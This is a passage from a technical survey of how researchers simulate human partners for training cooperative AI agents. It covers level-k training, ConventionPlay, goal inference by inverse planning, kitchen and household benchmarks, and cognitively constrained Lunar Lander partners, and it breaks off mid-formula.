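Training with the cognitive hierarchy did worse than level-k training, although the hierarchy describes people more realistically. Its Poisson distribution, with λ = 2, gave even the level-5 policy mostly level-1 and level-2 partners. Cui and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to give fewer hints because hints from such weak players are unreliable. A distribution that describes people well may therefore be poor for training if its lower levels play far worse than anyone who knows the rules.

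The study included no games with people. Its scores with the proxy can't be compared with the human scores in the other-play study, because Cui and colleagues gave a team zero points for losing all its lives, while Hu and colleagues let it keep the points it had. Even the best agent scored almost 7 points less with the proxy than in cross-play, so it did not learn the conventions of human players just because private conventions were removed.

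### Partners who can adapt among a few conventions

A random level-0 player is useful when the developer wants to avoid conventions. If people already have their own conventions, each level-0 player can instead follow one of those conventions. An agent trained only with such players learns to follow whatever its partner is doing, even if the partner knows a better way and would gladly switch.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add partners who can switch. Training has three stages:

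1. Self-play with different random seeds produces a set of level-0 partners, each with a fixed convention. The program plays every pair together and groups the policies that score well with the same partners, treating each group as one convention.
2. Each level-1 partner trains with policies from a few of these groups, at least two but never all of them. It learns to recognise and follow those conventions and no others.
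3. The agent trains with the fixed partners and the adaptable ones together.

The agent can't tell at the start whether its partner is fixed or adaptable, so it has to experiment. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, one convention scores 10 points a round, another scores 6, and a mismatch scores nothing. The partner starts with the 6-point convention. If the agent follows at once, the pair scores 120. If the agent tries the 10-point convention for 3 rounds first, the pair scores 170 with an adaptable partner who then switches, or 102 with a fixed partner, to whom the agent then gives in. Trying raises the expected score if more than about 26% of partners can adapt, so the agent's persistence depends on the share of adaptable partners the developer includes.

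An earlier workshop version by Sriraman and colleagues limited the adaptable partners more crudely, by training each one only with policies whose self-play scores fell below a ceiling. Grouping policies by their compatible partners improves on this because a score ceiling could not separate two different conventions with similar scores.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in a matching game with eight actions, a task in which two players meet at one of six landmarks, and an assembly task with five ways to build an object. The table covers the case where every convention has a different value, and gives scores as a percentage of the highest possible score in each task. Many test partners could not reach that maximum with any partner. Each result is compared with that of the best of seven other agents.

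| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Assembly | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The large difference in assembly comes from a deadlock in which each player waits for the other to commit to a method. ConventionPlay's agent breaks the deadlock by starting first. In the matching game with a partner fixed on the worst action, it tried alternatives for 3 to 6 rounds before giving in, while most other agents conformed within 1 to 3 rounds.

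Sriraman and colleagues report that this behaviour lowers performance with fixed partners by 0 to 5%, but the loss was sometimes larger. In a version of the assembly task where some methods earned higher rewards than others, their agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best alternative scored 81.3.

The adaptable test partners came from the same procedure as those in training, which favours ConventionPlay. The agent also did better than the alternatives when paired with adaptable partners that Sriraman and colleagues wrote by hand, though its lead in the matching game was small (17.2 against 15.9). All of the partners were programs, so it is still unknown how many people would switch conventions, or how long they would put up with an agent that refuses to follow them. Simulating a partner who learns an entirely new convention during play would require a different model, because these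 partners choose among conventions they already know.

### Comparing the models with human choices

People who reason about each other can also be modeled without limiting them to a finite number of levels. Suppose working together pays each person 10, working alone pays 6, and trying to work with someone who stays away pays nothing. Joining in is worthwhile only if the other person will join with a probability of at least 0.6, but the other person faces the same calculation. An event is a common *p*-belief when everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

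Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, gave an exact way to compute this endless hierarchy when the number of possible situations is finite. In their matched *p*-belief model, a person becomes gradually more likely to join in as the shared belief grows stronger, rather than switching at a sharp threshold. They compared the model with choices people made in an earlier coordination experiment. They explored its use for human-agent teams only in simulation, so the study provides evidence about how people decide, but not about whether an agent with this model works better with them.

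Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), did pair people with agents at different levels. Their cognitive model also allows for learning, since people's choices change as they discover what works. It comes from instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar experiences. Each memory, or instance, holds a situation, an action and its outcome *u*. The value of an option is a weighted average of remembered outcomes:

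$$V(a)=\sum_i P_i\,u_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{\exp(A_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(A_j/\tau)}.$$

The activation *A* of a memory is higher if the experience was recent, happened often or resembles the present situation. It also includes random noise. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weighting favors the most active memories. Suppose a choice saved 20 people four trials ago and 40 people one trial ago. With the default settings, and ignoring similarity and noise, the recent memory gets 88% of the weight and the choice has a value of about 37.5.

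In the rescue task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms, which differ in size, distance and fire intensity. The number of people they can rescue depends on both choices. For example, if both rooms are at distance 100 with a fire intensity of 8, then by the task's formulas the medic can rescue 20 people alone and the firefighter 27, so they save 47 if they split up. If they go to the same room, the firefighter suppresses the fire and the medic can rescue 52, for a total of 79. But they can't rescue more people than the room holds, so they should go together to a room with 100 victims and split up if each room has only 30.

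The 90 trials were divided equally into those where the pair should stay together, those where they should separate, and those where one room was best for each player whatever the other did.

Seow and colleagues built agents at two levels. The level-1 agent learns which rooms yield rewards and ignores its partner. The level-2 agent contains a level-1 model of its partner, uses it to predict which room the partner will choose, and chooses the best room given that prediction. After each trial, it adds the partner's choice and the outcome to the model's memory. The agent therefore runs its simulated partner at every decision instead of training with it beforehand.

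When Seow and colleagues paired these programs with each other, teams of one level-1 and one level-2 player did best. As the two-room example predicts, the advantage was clear when the players had to separate, smaller when they had to stay together, and absent when one room was best regardless.

They then recruited 240 people online and kept 194 after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave nonsensical answers. Each person played with a level-1 agent, a level-2 agent, a random partner or an optimal one. Participants couldn't see their partner's choices, which was meant to keep them at level 1, where a level-2 agent should help most. On a scale from the worst possible result in each trial (0) to the best (1), teams scored:

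| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Level-2 agent | 0.64 |
| Level-1 agent | 0.65 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

The advantage had disappeared. In a regression, the estimated effect of having a level-2 agent instead of a level-1 agent was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.008. A benefit of even 0.01 is therefore unlikely, although the true uncertainty is probably larger because the 17,460 trials came from only 194 people and each person's trials resemble one another. The optimal partner's score shows that teams could have done much better.

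Poor prediction is one likely reason. With default settings, the level-1 model matched at most 65% of people's choices, and reached that figure only by the end of the experiment. The level-2 agent therefore chose its room based on predictions that were wrong at least a third of the time.

Seow and colleagues next fitted five parameters of the model to each participant, including how fast memories fade and how much each feature of a room matters. The fitted models matched 80% of choices by the fifth block of three trials. That figure overstates how well the model predicts people's choices, because the parameters were fitted to the same choices used to measure the match. A fairer test would fit the model to a person's early trials and predict the later ones.

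To see whether better prediction would help the team, the researchers replayed each participant's recorded choices with an agent that contained the fitted model. The fitted level-2 agent did better than the default version in trials where the players had to separate, and the improvement grew over time. But the replay couldn't show how participants would have responded to the agent's choices. If the agent had chosen different rooms in the real experiment, participants would have seen different payoffs and might have learned to choose differently. The agent's model had also been fitted to the same choices it was tested on, which would be impossible with a new partner. The replay supports the claim that accurate prediction helps, but not that a level-2 agent can predict that accurately during a live game.

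Seow and colleagues offer another explanation, that some participants reasoned about their partner even though they couldn't see its choices. If so, these participants were playing at level 2 with a level-2 agent, and could collide with it just as the level-2 rescuers collide in room B. Fitting the parameters of a level-1 model more closely would not prevent this, because the model would still have the wrong depth of reasoning.

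## Building a partner that plans toward goals in household and kitchen tasks

In the two-room rescue, each player made a single choice, so a developer could list the value of every option by hand. Cooking a meal or setting a table takes dozens of steps, and a step such as picking up a knife is useful only because of what the person wants to do next. A simulated partner for these tasks needs a goal, beliefs about where things are, and a planner that uses both to choose actions.

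Inverse planning works backwards from someone's actions to the goals that would explain them. An agent needs it to help a person whose goal is hidden. A simulated partner also needs it to respond to the agent's goal and not only to its position.

### Inferring a recipe from two steps

For each possible goal *g*, the planner calculates the value *Q_g*(*s*, *b*) of taking action *b* in state *s*. Boltzmann rationality turns these values into action probabilities μ*_g*. After watching *T* actions, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

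$$P(g\mid s_{1:T},b_{1:T})=\frac{P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_g(b_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{g'}P(g')\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{g'}(b_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose a cook is making either soup or salad, and the two are equally likely at first. At each step the cook can move towards the pot or towards the chopping board. Moving towards the pot is worth 1 more than moving towards the board if the goal is soup, and 1 less if it is salad. The cook takes two steps towards the pot.

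If β = 2, a cook making soup takes each of these steps with probability 0.88, and a cook making salad takes it with probability 0.12. Each step multiplies the odds of soup by e² (about 7.4), so the observer's belief in soup rises to 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. If β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and two steps raise the belief only to 0.73.

If the observer assumes the wrong value of β, it will be overconfident or too cautious. Suppose the cook's true β is 0.5 but the observer assumes 2. After two steps, the observer will be 98% sure of a conclusion that is wrong 27% of the time. An agent that helps only when its belief exceeds 0.9 would then start helping, although with the right β it would wait for five steps. One remedy is to treat β as unknown. If the observer initially gives 0.5 and 2 equal probability, its belief after two steps is 0.88.

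People's judgements can follow this calculation closely. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2016), Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum showed 29 people the paths of workers in a simulated warehouse and asked which items were on the workers' delivery lists. A model that treated the items as subgoals predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately, without searching for lists shared across paths.

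The modelled worker almost always chose the best action. Each step carried a penalty of 2 and β was 6, so an action that wasted one step was less than a hundred-thousandth as likely as the best one. Any detour was therefore strong evidence that the worker wanted the item it led to. The participants practised an example job first, but the experiment measured only how they interpreted the workers' paths, so it doesn't show that people choose their own paths as the modelled worker does. Nakahashi and colleagues also built a helper that inferred a worker's list and fetched items on it, but they tested the helper only in simulation.

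### Sharing the work in a kitchen

Two cooks who both know the recipe still have to decide who does what. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called Bayesian Delegation. The developer breaks the recipe into sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and putting both on a plate. The program then infers an allocation, which lists the sub-task each cook is doing. With two cooks and two available sub-tasks, there are four possible allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same sub-task.

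At each step, the program:

1. Rules out allocations that include a sub-task nobody can start yet, and gives more prior weight to those that the cooks can finish sooner.
2. Updates the probability of each allocation by Bayes' rule, using a Boltzmann likelihood for both cooks' past actions.
3. Picks the most probable allocation and plans its own next move.

If the cooks have different sub-tasks, the program uses level-1 reasoning: it predicts the other cook's route by assuming that everyone else stands still, then plans its best response. If they share a sub-task, it plans as though it controlled both cooks, so it can find solutions such as passing a tomato over a counter that neither cook can cross.

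As a simulated partner, this program receives the recipe and the state of the whole kitchen, but it has to infer what the agent is doing, and it adjusts its own plans accordingly. Wang and colleagues compared it with four simpler versions in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps each version took to finish, with a limit of 100.

| Version | With a copy of itself | In cross-play with the other versions |
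|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what the other cook is doing | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Much of the improvement comes from letting the cooks share a sub-task, which is essential when a counter separates them. Updating beliefs saved only about two steps on average, though it helped more with a salad that the cooks could assemble in three orders. In cross-play, the full method beat the version with equal starting probabilities by 0.6 steps, which is within the margin of error.

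In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two programs cooking and judged which sub-tasks each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other versions did. None of them cooked with the program, so the study doesn't show whether it behaves like a human cook or works well with one.

Inferring a person's goal is harder when recipes share steps. If soup and salad both begin with fetching an onion, that step is equally likely under either goal, so the observer's belief in each stays at 0.5. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* that Bayesian Delegation gives such overlapping steps too much weight and is slow to settle on a goal. Their robot steers the person towards points where different goals require different actions. It could fetch the onion itself,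 for example, leaving the cook to choose between the pot and the chopping board.

To find these points, the robot compares the actions it predicts under each goal. While both recipes need an onion, the predictions are identical. At the choice between pot and board with β = 2, the probability of going to the pot is 0.88 under one goal and 0.12 under the other, a difference of 0.76. The planner balances this information against progress with the meal.

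Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with a physical robot on up to 30 meals, and report that it made earlier and more accurate inferences than Bayesian Delegation did. The method assumes that the person's goal is on a known list and doesn't change during the task. For each goal, the developer also supplies a bank of policies covering the ways a person might pursue it.

### Goal prediction tested with people

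Few of these studies let people act on their own goals while an agent tries to predict them. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) did, whereas an earlier study of the same method had used only simulated humans. These took the best action with a fixed probability and otherwise acted at random, so they were as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one.

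In the new experiment, 196 people each worked with three virtual robots to visit a set of locations as quickly as possible. Some locations needed both players at once. One robot kept to its original plan unless that plan became impossible. A second replanned each time the person reached a location. The third tried to predict where the person was heading and replanned on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot used Bayesian inference with a Boltzmann likelihood. For the other half, the program gave it the person's choice.

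The robot using Bayesian inference predicted the wrong destination for the person 27% of the time. Teams still finished an average of 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the robot that waited for the person to arrive, and 0.52 seconds sooner with the waiting robot than with the fixed one. When the predictive robot's predictions were always correct, teams finished 0.69 seconds sooner with it than with the waiting robot. People also preferred the predictive robot and rated it higher for qualities such as trust and fluency.

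The robot's model of people was too simple, because it assumed that they would follow the best joint plan after reaching the location they were heading to. Liu and colleagues suggest this did little harm because the robot replanned as soon as someone deviated. An agent that commits to a long plan would lack this protection.

The experiment only partly tested whether the robot could infer where a person was going, because the program generated the movements the robot observed. Participants clicked on a destination, and the program moved their character there along a curved path. The researchers chose this path partly so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong.

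### A household partner that searches for a plan

Both players can see everything in the kitchens described so far, but in a home the plates may be in a closed cabinet. Watch-And-Help, a challenge that Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced in 2020, provides a simulated human for this setting. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes the challenge's two phases. The agent first watches a demonstration of a household task and infers the goal. It then helps its partner reach that goal in a new environment, which tests whether it understood the demonstration.

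The simulated human plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions in an internal simulation and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), the simulated human bases its plans on its own goal. It can therefore adjust when the agent moves a plate, but unlike Bayesian Delegation, it doesn't work out what the agent intends to do next.

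A person can also control the simulated human's character. *NOPA* (2023) describes a version of the challenge in which the agent gets no demonstration and has to infer the goal while helping. Its human experiment used the same ten test episodes with the built-in planner and with human players, so easier tasks for one group cannot explain a difference between simulated and human partners.

Inferring household goals also takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them. The agent may not know which objects the person wants, how many, or where they should go. If a goal can include up to three each of plates, forks, glasses and cupcakes, all to be put in one of two places, there are 510 possible goals. An observer that also considers three values of β must score 1,530 combinations after every action, and each goal needs its own plan. A shorter list of goals saves time, but the observer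 can't infer a goal that isn't on it.

### A partner that gives instructions

When people say what they want, they usually leave something out. Someone setting the table for three might put down three plates and ask, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A helper can infer from the plates how many to bring. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an agent that combines evidence from what a person says and does.

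The agent models the human as someone who makes a joint plan for what the human will do and what the agent should do. The modeled human chooses joint actions by Boltzmann rationality, with the expected cost of reaching the goal in place of reward, and may speak at any step. To generate speech, the model looks a few steps ahead in the plan and selects some of the important actions at random, which a large language model then puts into words.

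This speaker is simpler than the one in the Rational Speech Acts model because it doesn't compare alternative wordings to find the clearest one for the listener. Its instructions are useful because they come from a plan, and the agent interprets them by working out which plans would make them likely. In the soup example with β = 0.5, two steps towards the pot gave odds of 2.7 to 1 for soup. If the cook then asks for a bowl, and that request is three times as likely from someone making soup, the odds rise to 8.2 to 1 and the agent's belief that the cook is making soup rises to 0.89.

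The agent has to leave its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, an agent that had been standing still could conclude that the human's goal needs no help, because the joint plan for a goal that did need help would have required the agent to move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count only the human's actions and words as evidence about the goal. The agent then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

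To reduce the computation needed for planning, the program searches only near the current state and reuses its earlier results. It also assumes that the players take turns. It still scores every possible goal, which was feasible with four coloured gems in a puzzle game or 6 to 12 household tasks, but would not be with many more goals.

The tests used 30 puzzle problems and 25 household ones. The simulated human knew the goal and followed a joint plan, but stopped relying on it when the agent was clearly not following it. In the puzzle game, the agent gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, against 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. Agents without the full method took 26% to 68% longer to reach the goal in that game. These figures somewhat favour the full agent, because the simulated human planned much as the agent assumed. The tests with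 cloned Overcooked partners showed that a planning agent can do far worse when its model of its partner is slightly wrong.

A hundred people also judged puzzle problems, with 50 ratings per problem. They saw the human character's moves and instruction, then chose the likely goals and the best way to help. The agent's goal inferences correlated with their average answers at 0.93, and its choices of help at 0.96. But these people were interpreting instructions, which is the agent's job, and the researchers had written the problems based on communication they had seen in exploratory studies. The ratings therefore can't show how well the simulated human represents people who need help.

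### Deciding what is worth saying

When each player sees only part of a home, the agent may know something useful that its partner doesn't. Speaking takes time and attention, though, so the agent also has to decide whether the information is worth sharing. In GOMA, short for goal-oriented mental alignment, the agent tracks what it believes about the home, what it thinks the human believes, and what the human is probably trying to do. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, score each fact the agent could share by how much it would change the human's plan:

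$$R(\text{share})=\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{after}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{before}}\right)-C.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much hearing the fact changes the human's predicted action probabilities, and *C* is the penalty for speaking. The score for asking a question is similar, but uses the change in the agent's own plan. If nothing scores above 0, the agent stays silent.

Suppose the human is equally likely to look for plates in the fridge or on the coffee table, and the agent knows they are on the table. If the agent says so, the human will go straight to the table. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, so with *C* = 0.5 the agent speaks. If the human was already 90% likely to go to the table, the divergence is only 0.11 and the agent says nothing. The score is an approximation because it measures how much the plan changes, not how many steps the change saves, so redirecting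 someone from the next cabinet scores as highly as redirecting them from another room.

Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA in an Overcooked kitchen split into two rooms, where neither player could see into the other's room. The simulated human and every version of the agent used the planner from Bayesian Delegation. Total cost counted one unit for each step and each message, plus a penalty for food that went cold. GOMA's total cost averaged 58.1, compared with 65.1 for an agent that never spoke. An agent that reported every completed sub-goal and regularly asked about progress did worse than the silent agent, averaging 72.0.

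The household test had 25 simulated scenarios, each run three times, with the tree-search human from Watch-And-Help. This simulated human knew its own goal but not where everything was. It answered the agent's questions and asked for help by naming some of the things it needed. With GOMA, teams worked 55.8% faster than the simulated human alone. Another agent, which made random remarks about objects the human hadn't located, did slightly better than a silent agent because its remarks were occasionally useful.

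Twelve people then took the simulated human's place. Each completed five trials, one alone and one with each type of agent. GOMA again gave the largest speedup, and people rated it the most helpful. The agent that made random remarks lost its small advantage over the silent one, because people stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant messages.

The simulated human had no such limit on its patience, so the simulation made an agent that talked too much look better than it was. Changing the planner's β would not correct this, because β doesn't represent a person's willingness to keep listening. The experiment had only 12 trials for each type of agent, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

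### A partner with a daily routine

All of these partners have one task at a time and do nothing outside it. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that helps the same person over several days and can learn their habits. Its ten simulated people live in five homes in the Habitat 3.0 simulator, and each person has a written profile with personality traits. Every simulated hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., a language model uses the person's profile, the time, the surroundings and relevant memories of earlier behaviour to generate an intention and the tasks that follow from it.

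A personality description and a memory determine this partner's behaviour, rather than an explicit value function. Developers can therefore give it a wide range of activities without listing every goal, but they can't calculate how likely an action is under each goal as directly as they can with a Boltzmann planner.

The agent can't see the current intention. It can act on its best guess or ask, and He and colleagues measure whether asking is worthwhile by

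$$U=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\text{questions per step}}.$$

The score penalizes questions, so an agent that asks one at every second step needs 90% accuracy to match the 0.60 scored by an agent that gives the right help 60% of the time without asking. Agents that could ask questions generally identified intentions and tasks better than those that could not. The agent that asked most often was accurate but inefficient, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

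As evidence that these partners are realistic, He and colleagues cite checks from COOPERA, the earlier project whose method they follow. One check compared simulated intentions with those that real people reported over several days, using a language-based score of how similar they were in meaning. The score was 0.81 when the simulation used the matching person's profile, 0.55 when it used a generic prompt, and 0.52 when it was paired with the wrong person. On a second similarity measure, the scores for the same three conditions were 0.77, 0.54 and 0.54. In user studies, people recognised the same simulated person across different behaviours 76% of the time and matched behaviour to a description of traits 71% of the time.

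These results are good evidence that a profile makes a simulated routine more like a particular person's. They don't validate the ten partners individually, since those profiles are synthetic and there are no real routines to compare them with. The comparison also concerns what people intend to do during the day, whereas the agent's success depends on how people react to its help and questions.

The answers to those questions are the least realistic part of the simulation. When the agent asks about an intention, the simulated person reveals the true one, and the agent uses it in place of its own guess. The agent receives the same penalty for each question, whether it is the first of the day or the tenth. Real people may answer vaguely or not yet know what they want, and GOMA's participants ignored an agent that talked too much. An agent trained with PACT's partners could learn to ask more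 often than people would tolerate.

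## Giving a partner human limits of perception, reaction time and judgement

A simulated partner that sees everything and acts instantly doesn't seem superhuman in a kitchen game that advances one step at a time. But in a game that runs at 50 frames a second, it reacts faster than any person, and an agent that trains with it comes to depend on corrections that people can't make in time. Developers can delay the partner's actions, blur its view or distort its judgement, but they then need to know how someone with those limits would behave. With computational rationality, they predict this by assuming that people do whatever earns the most reward within the limits of their minds and bodies.

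### Doing the best possible within limits

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, he proposed in 1955 to replace the perfectly rational decision maker of economics with one who has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. In the notation used so far, a partner with limits *c* follows the policy

$$\mu_c=\arg\max_{\mu\in M_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t\right],$$

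where *M_c* contains only the policies that someone with those limits could carry out.

*A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a model with human limits. The developer specifies the task, the reward and an "internal environment" of perception, attention, memory and body. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy. A simulated typist, for example, sees sharply only where it is looking, so it must choose between watching the keyboard and checking the text. It learns from the reward when to glance up, whereas in an older framework such as ACT-R the developer would write a rule for this.

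Suppose a simulated driver approaches a stop line at 20 metres a second, needs 40 metres to stop and takes half a second to react. The car covers 10 metres during the reaction, so if the driver decides to brake 40 metres from the line, it stops 10 metres past it. The best policy within this limit is to decide at 50 metres. If the reaction takes sometimes 0.3 seconds and sometimes 0.7, and overshooting is much worse than stopping short, the best policy is to decide at 54 metres. The driver becomes cautious even though the developer never gave it a preference for caution.

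Adding random errors to an ideal policy produces a different driver from one that learns with human limits. It brakes early on some occasions and late on others, but it never learns to leave a margin, because the errors are added after the learning. The errors are also too short. At 50 frames a second, a simulated pilot that picks a wrong key in 5% of frames makes 2.5 mistakes a second, and most of them last only 20 milliseconds. A person who misjudges a craft's tilt keeps pressing the wrong key until they notice. An agent can learn to compensate for that kind of mistake because it has time to respond.

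Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge a weakness in this approach. When a prediction fails, the modeller revises the assumed limits but keeps the assumption that people do their best. With enough freedom to add limits, a developer could explain almost any poor decision after the fact. The limits are more convincing when they come from separate measurements of human perception and movement.

### Sharing the controls of a lunar lander

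Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, based their simulated partner's limits on such measurements. They used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a craft must land gently on a pad between two flags, and split the controls. The agent fires the main engine, which slows the fall, and its partner fires the side thrusters, which tilt and steer the craft. Neither can land it alone or override the other. Both receive the same reward, which includes 100 points for a landing, minus up to 100 for missing the pad, and a loss of 100 for a crash. Using fuel also reduces the reward.

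Three delays slow the partner down:

| Stage | Average length | What the partner is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 80–110 ms | Seeing and deciding |
| Movement | 60–80 ms | Pressing the key |
| Recovery | 120–150 ms | Getting ready to start another action |

Each partner has its own averages within these ranges, and the delays for each key press come from an ex-Gaussian distribution. Each delay is the sum of a normally distributed part and an exponentially distributed part, and the exponential part produces occasional lapses. For processing and recovery, it averages 30 milliseconds but exceeds 100 about once in 28 draws. The partner must also hold any key for at least 80 milliseconds.

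The limits on perception follow Weber's law, which states that people notice a change only when it is a large enough proportion of what they are already perceiving. The partner registers a new horizontal or vertical speed *v* only when

$$|v-v_{\text{last}}|\ \ge\ \max\left(0.02,\ w\,|v_{\text{last}}|\right),$$

where *v*_last is the speed it last registered and *w* is between 7% and 11%. With *w* at 10%, a partner that has registered a speed of 1.0 goes on seeing 1.0 until the true speed falls to 0.9 or rises to 1.1. Slow changes add up until it notices them. The minimum of 0.02 prevents it from becoming infinitely sensitive as the craft comes to rest.

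Tilt has a similar threshold. A partner with average eyesight needs a change of about 3.6 degrees to notice it. The threshold drops to 0.9 degrees when the partner believes the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles best near the vertical and horizontal. One random number sets a partner's sensitivity to both speed and tilt, so partners that are good at judging one are also good at judging the other.

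Simmons and colleagues trained 45 of these partners, each flying alone with both controls, and then froze them. The agent started with what a solo pilot had learned about the physics and flew with a randomly chosen partner in each episode. Simmons and colleagues deliberately kept the partners from seeing whether the main engine was firing, although a person would see its exhaust, because a partner with perfect information about the agent in every frame would respond more readily than any person.

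### How closely the partners fly like people

To check the partners, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 people from their department and its circle of colleagues, all new to the game, to fly ten episodes alone. The 45 constrained partners and 45 unconstrained pilots flew the same episodes. The researchers described each pilot by 22 features, such as how long it held each key, and compared the groups by energy distance:

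$$\mathcal{E}=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

Here *X* and *X′* are two randomly chosen people, and *Y* and *Y′* are two randomly chosen programs of one kind. The formula takes the typical difference between a person and a program and subtracts the differences within each group, so variation within a group doesn't by itself make the two groups look far apart.

The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for the unconstrained pilots. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with 95% of splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The constrained partners therefore fly more like people than the unconstrained pilots do, but they remain distinguishable from people. They were closer to people than the unconstrained pilots were on 15 of the 22 features. The table gives some of the best and worst matches.

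| Feature | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Preference for one side (0 = none) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
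| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The close match in side-thruster presses matters most because the agent has to coordinate with those presses. But the constrained partners fire the side thrusters too often and correct a tilt in less than half the time people take.

That last figure is odd, because processing and movement alone take these partners at least 140 milliseconds on average. They must often begin a correction before they could have seen the tilt pass the angle at which the measurement starts. They can probably do this because the filter blurs the tilt but not the speed of rotation, which lets a partner predict where the tilt is heading, as Simmons and colleagues acknowledge. A developer therefore has to check that each limit restricts the behaviour it is meant to restrict.

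The partners also vary less than people when flying alone. The standard deviation of their average scores was 50 points, compared with 211 for people, who tended either to land consistently or to crash nearly every time.

### Cross-play results and the planned human trial

Simmons and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained in three other ways. Population-based training uses a group of pilots that learn with one another. Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, uses frozen partners saved at several skill levels. In joint training, the agent and one partner learn together. Ten agents of each type then played with 15 new partners of each kind.

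| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63 |
| Population-based | 277.9 | 242.9 | −35 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −48 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −20 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners did better with other kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. Much of this difference arises because constrained partners are the hardest to fly with, as every type of agent scored lowest with them. Any new kind of partner was therefore easier for the agent trained with constrained partners, while the other agents were tested with harder partners than they had trained with.

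A rough correction, using the published averages, is to leave out the constrained partners. The population-trained agent then loses about 10 points instead of 35 when its partners change, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent loses just over 22 instead of 48. Both agents still depend somewhat on the kind of partner they trained with, but less than they appear to in the table.

A fairer comparison pairs two agents with the same partners, of kinds neither trained with. Here the agent trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points below the population-trained agent and 4.0 above the Fictitious Co-Play agent, both within the margin of error. It clearly beat the jointly trained agent, by 27.5 points. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not hurt the agent's performance with competent ones, but it gave no overall lead over the two stronger methods.

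The scores with the constrained partners are the most relevant if people are about as hard to fly with as those partners. On those scores, the agent trained with constrained partners beat Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, but its 10.5-point lead over population-based training could be due to chance.

Simmons and colleagues have ethical approval for a trial with 100 people. Each person will fly 20 episodes alone, 20 with each of the four types of agent in random order, and 20 more alone, which takes about 20 minutes. They will train ten agents of each type separately, and ten people will fly with each one, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky training run. They will treat their hypothesis as supported only if their agent beats all three others. They do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

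### Impatience and misjudged risks

People who see well and react quickly can still make poor decisions. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) simulates people who are impatient or misjudge probabilities. A centaur is a person and an agent who act as one decision maker. The agent proposes each action, and the person accepts it or makes the effort to override it.

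The impatient person discounts rewards hyperbolically, so a reward *t* steps away loses value by the factor

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

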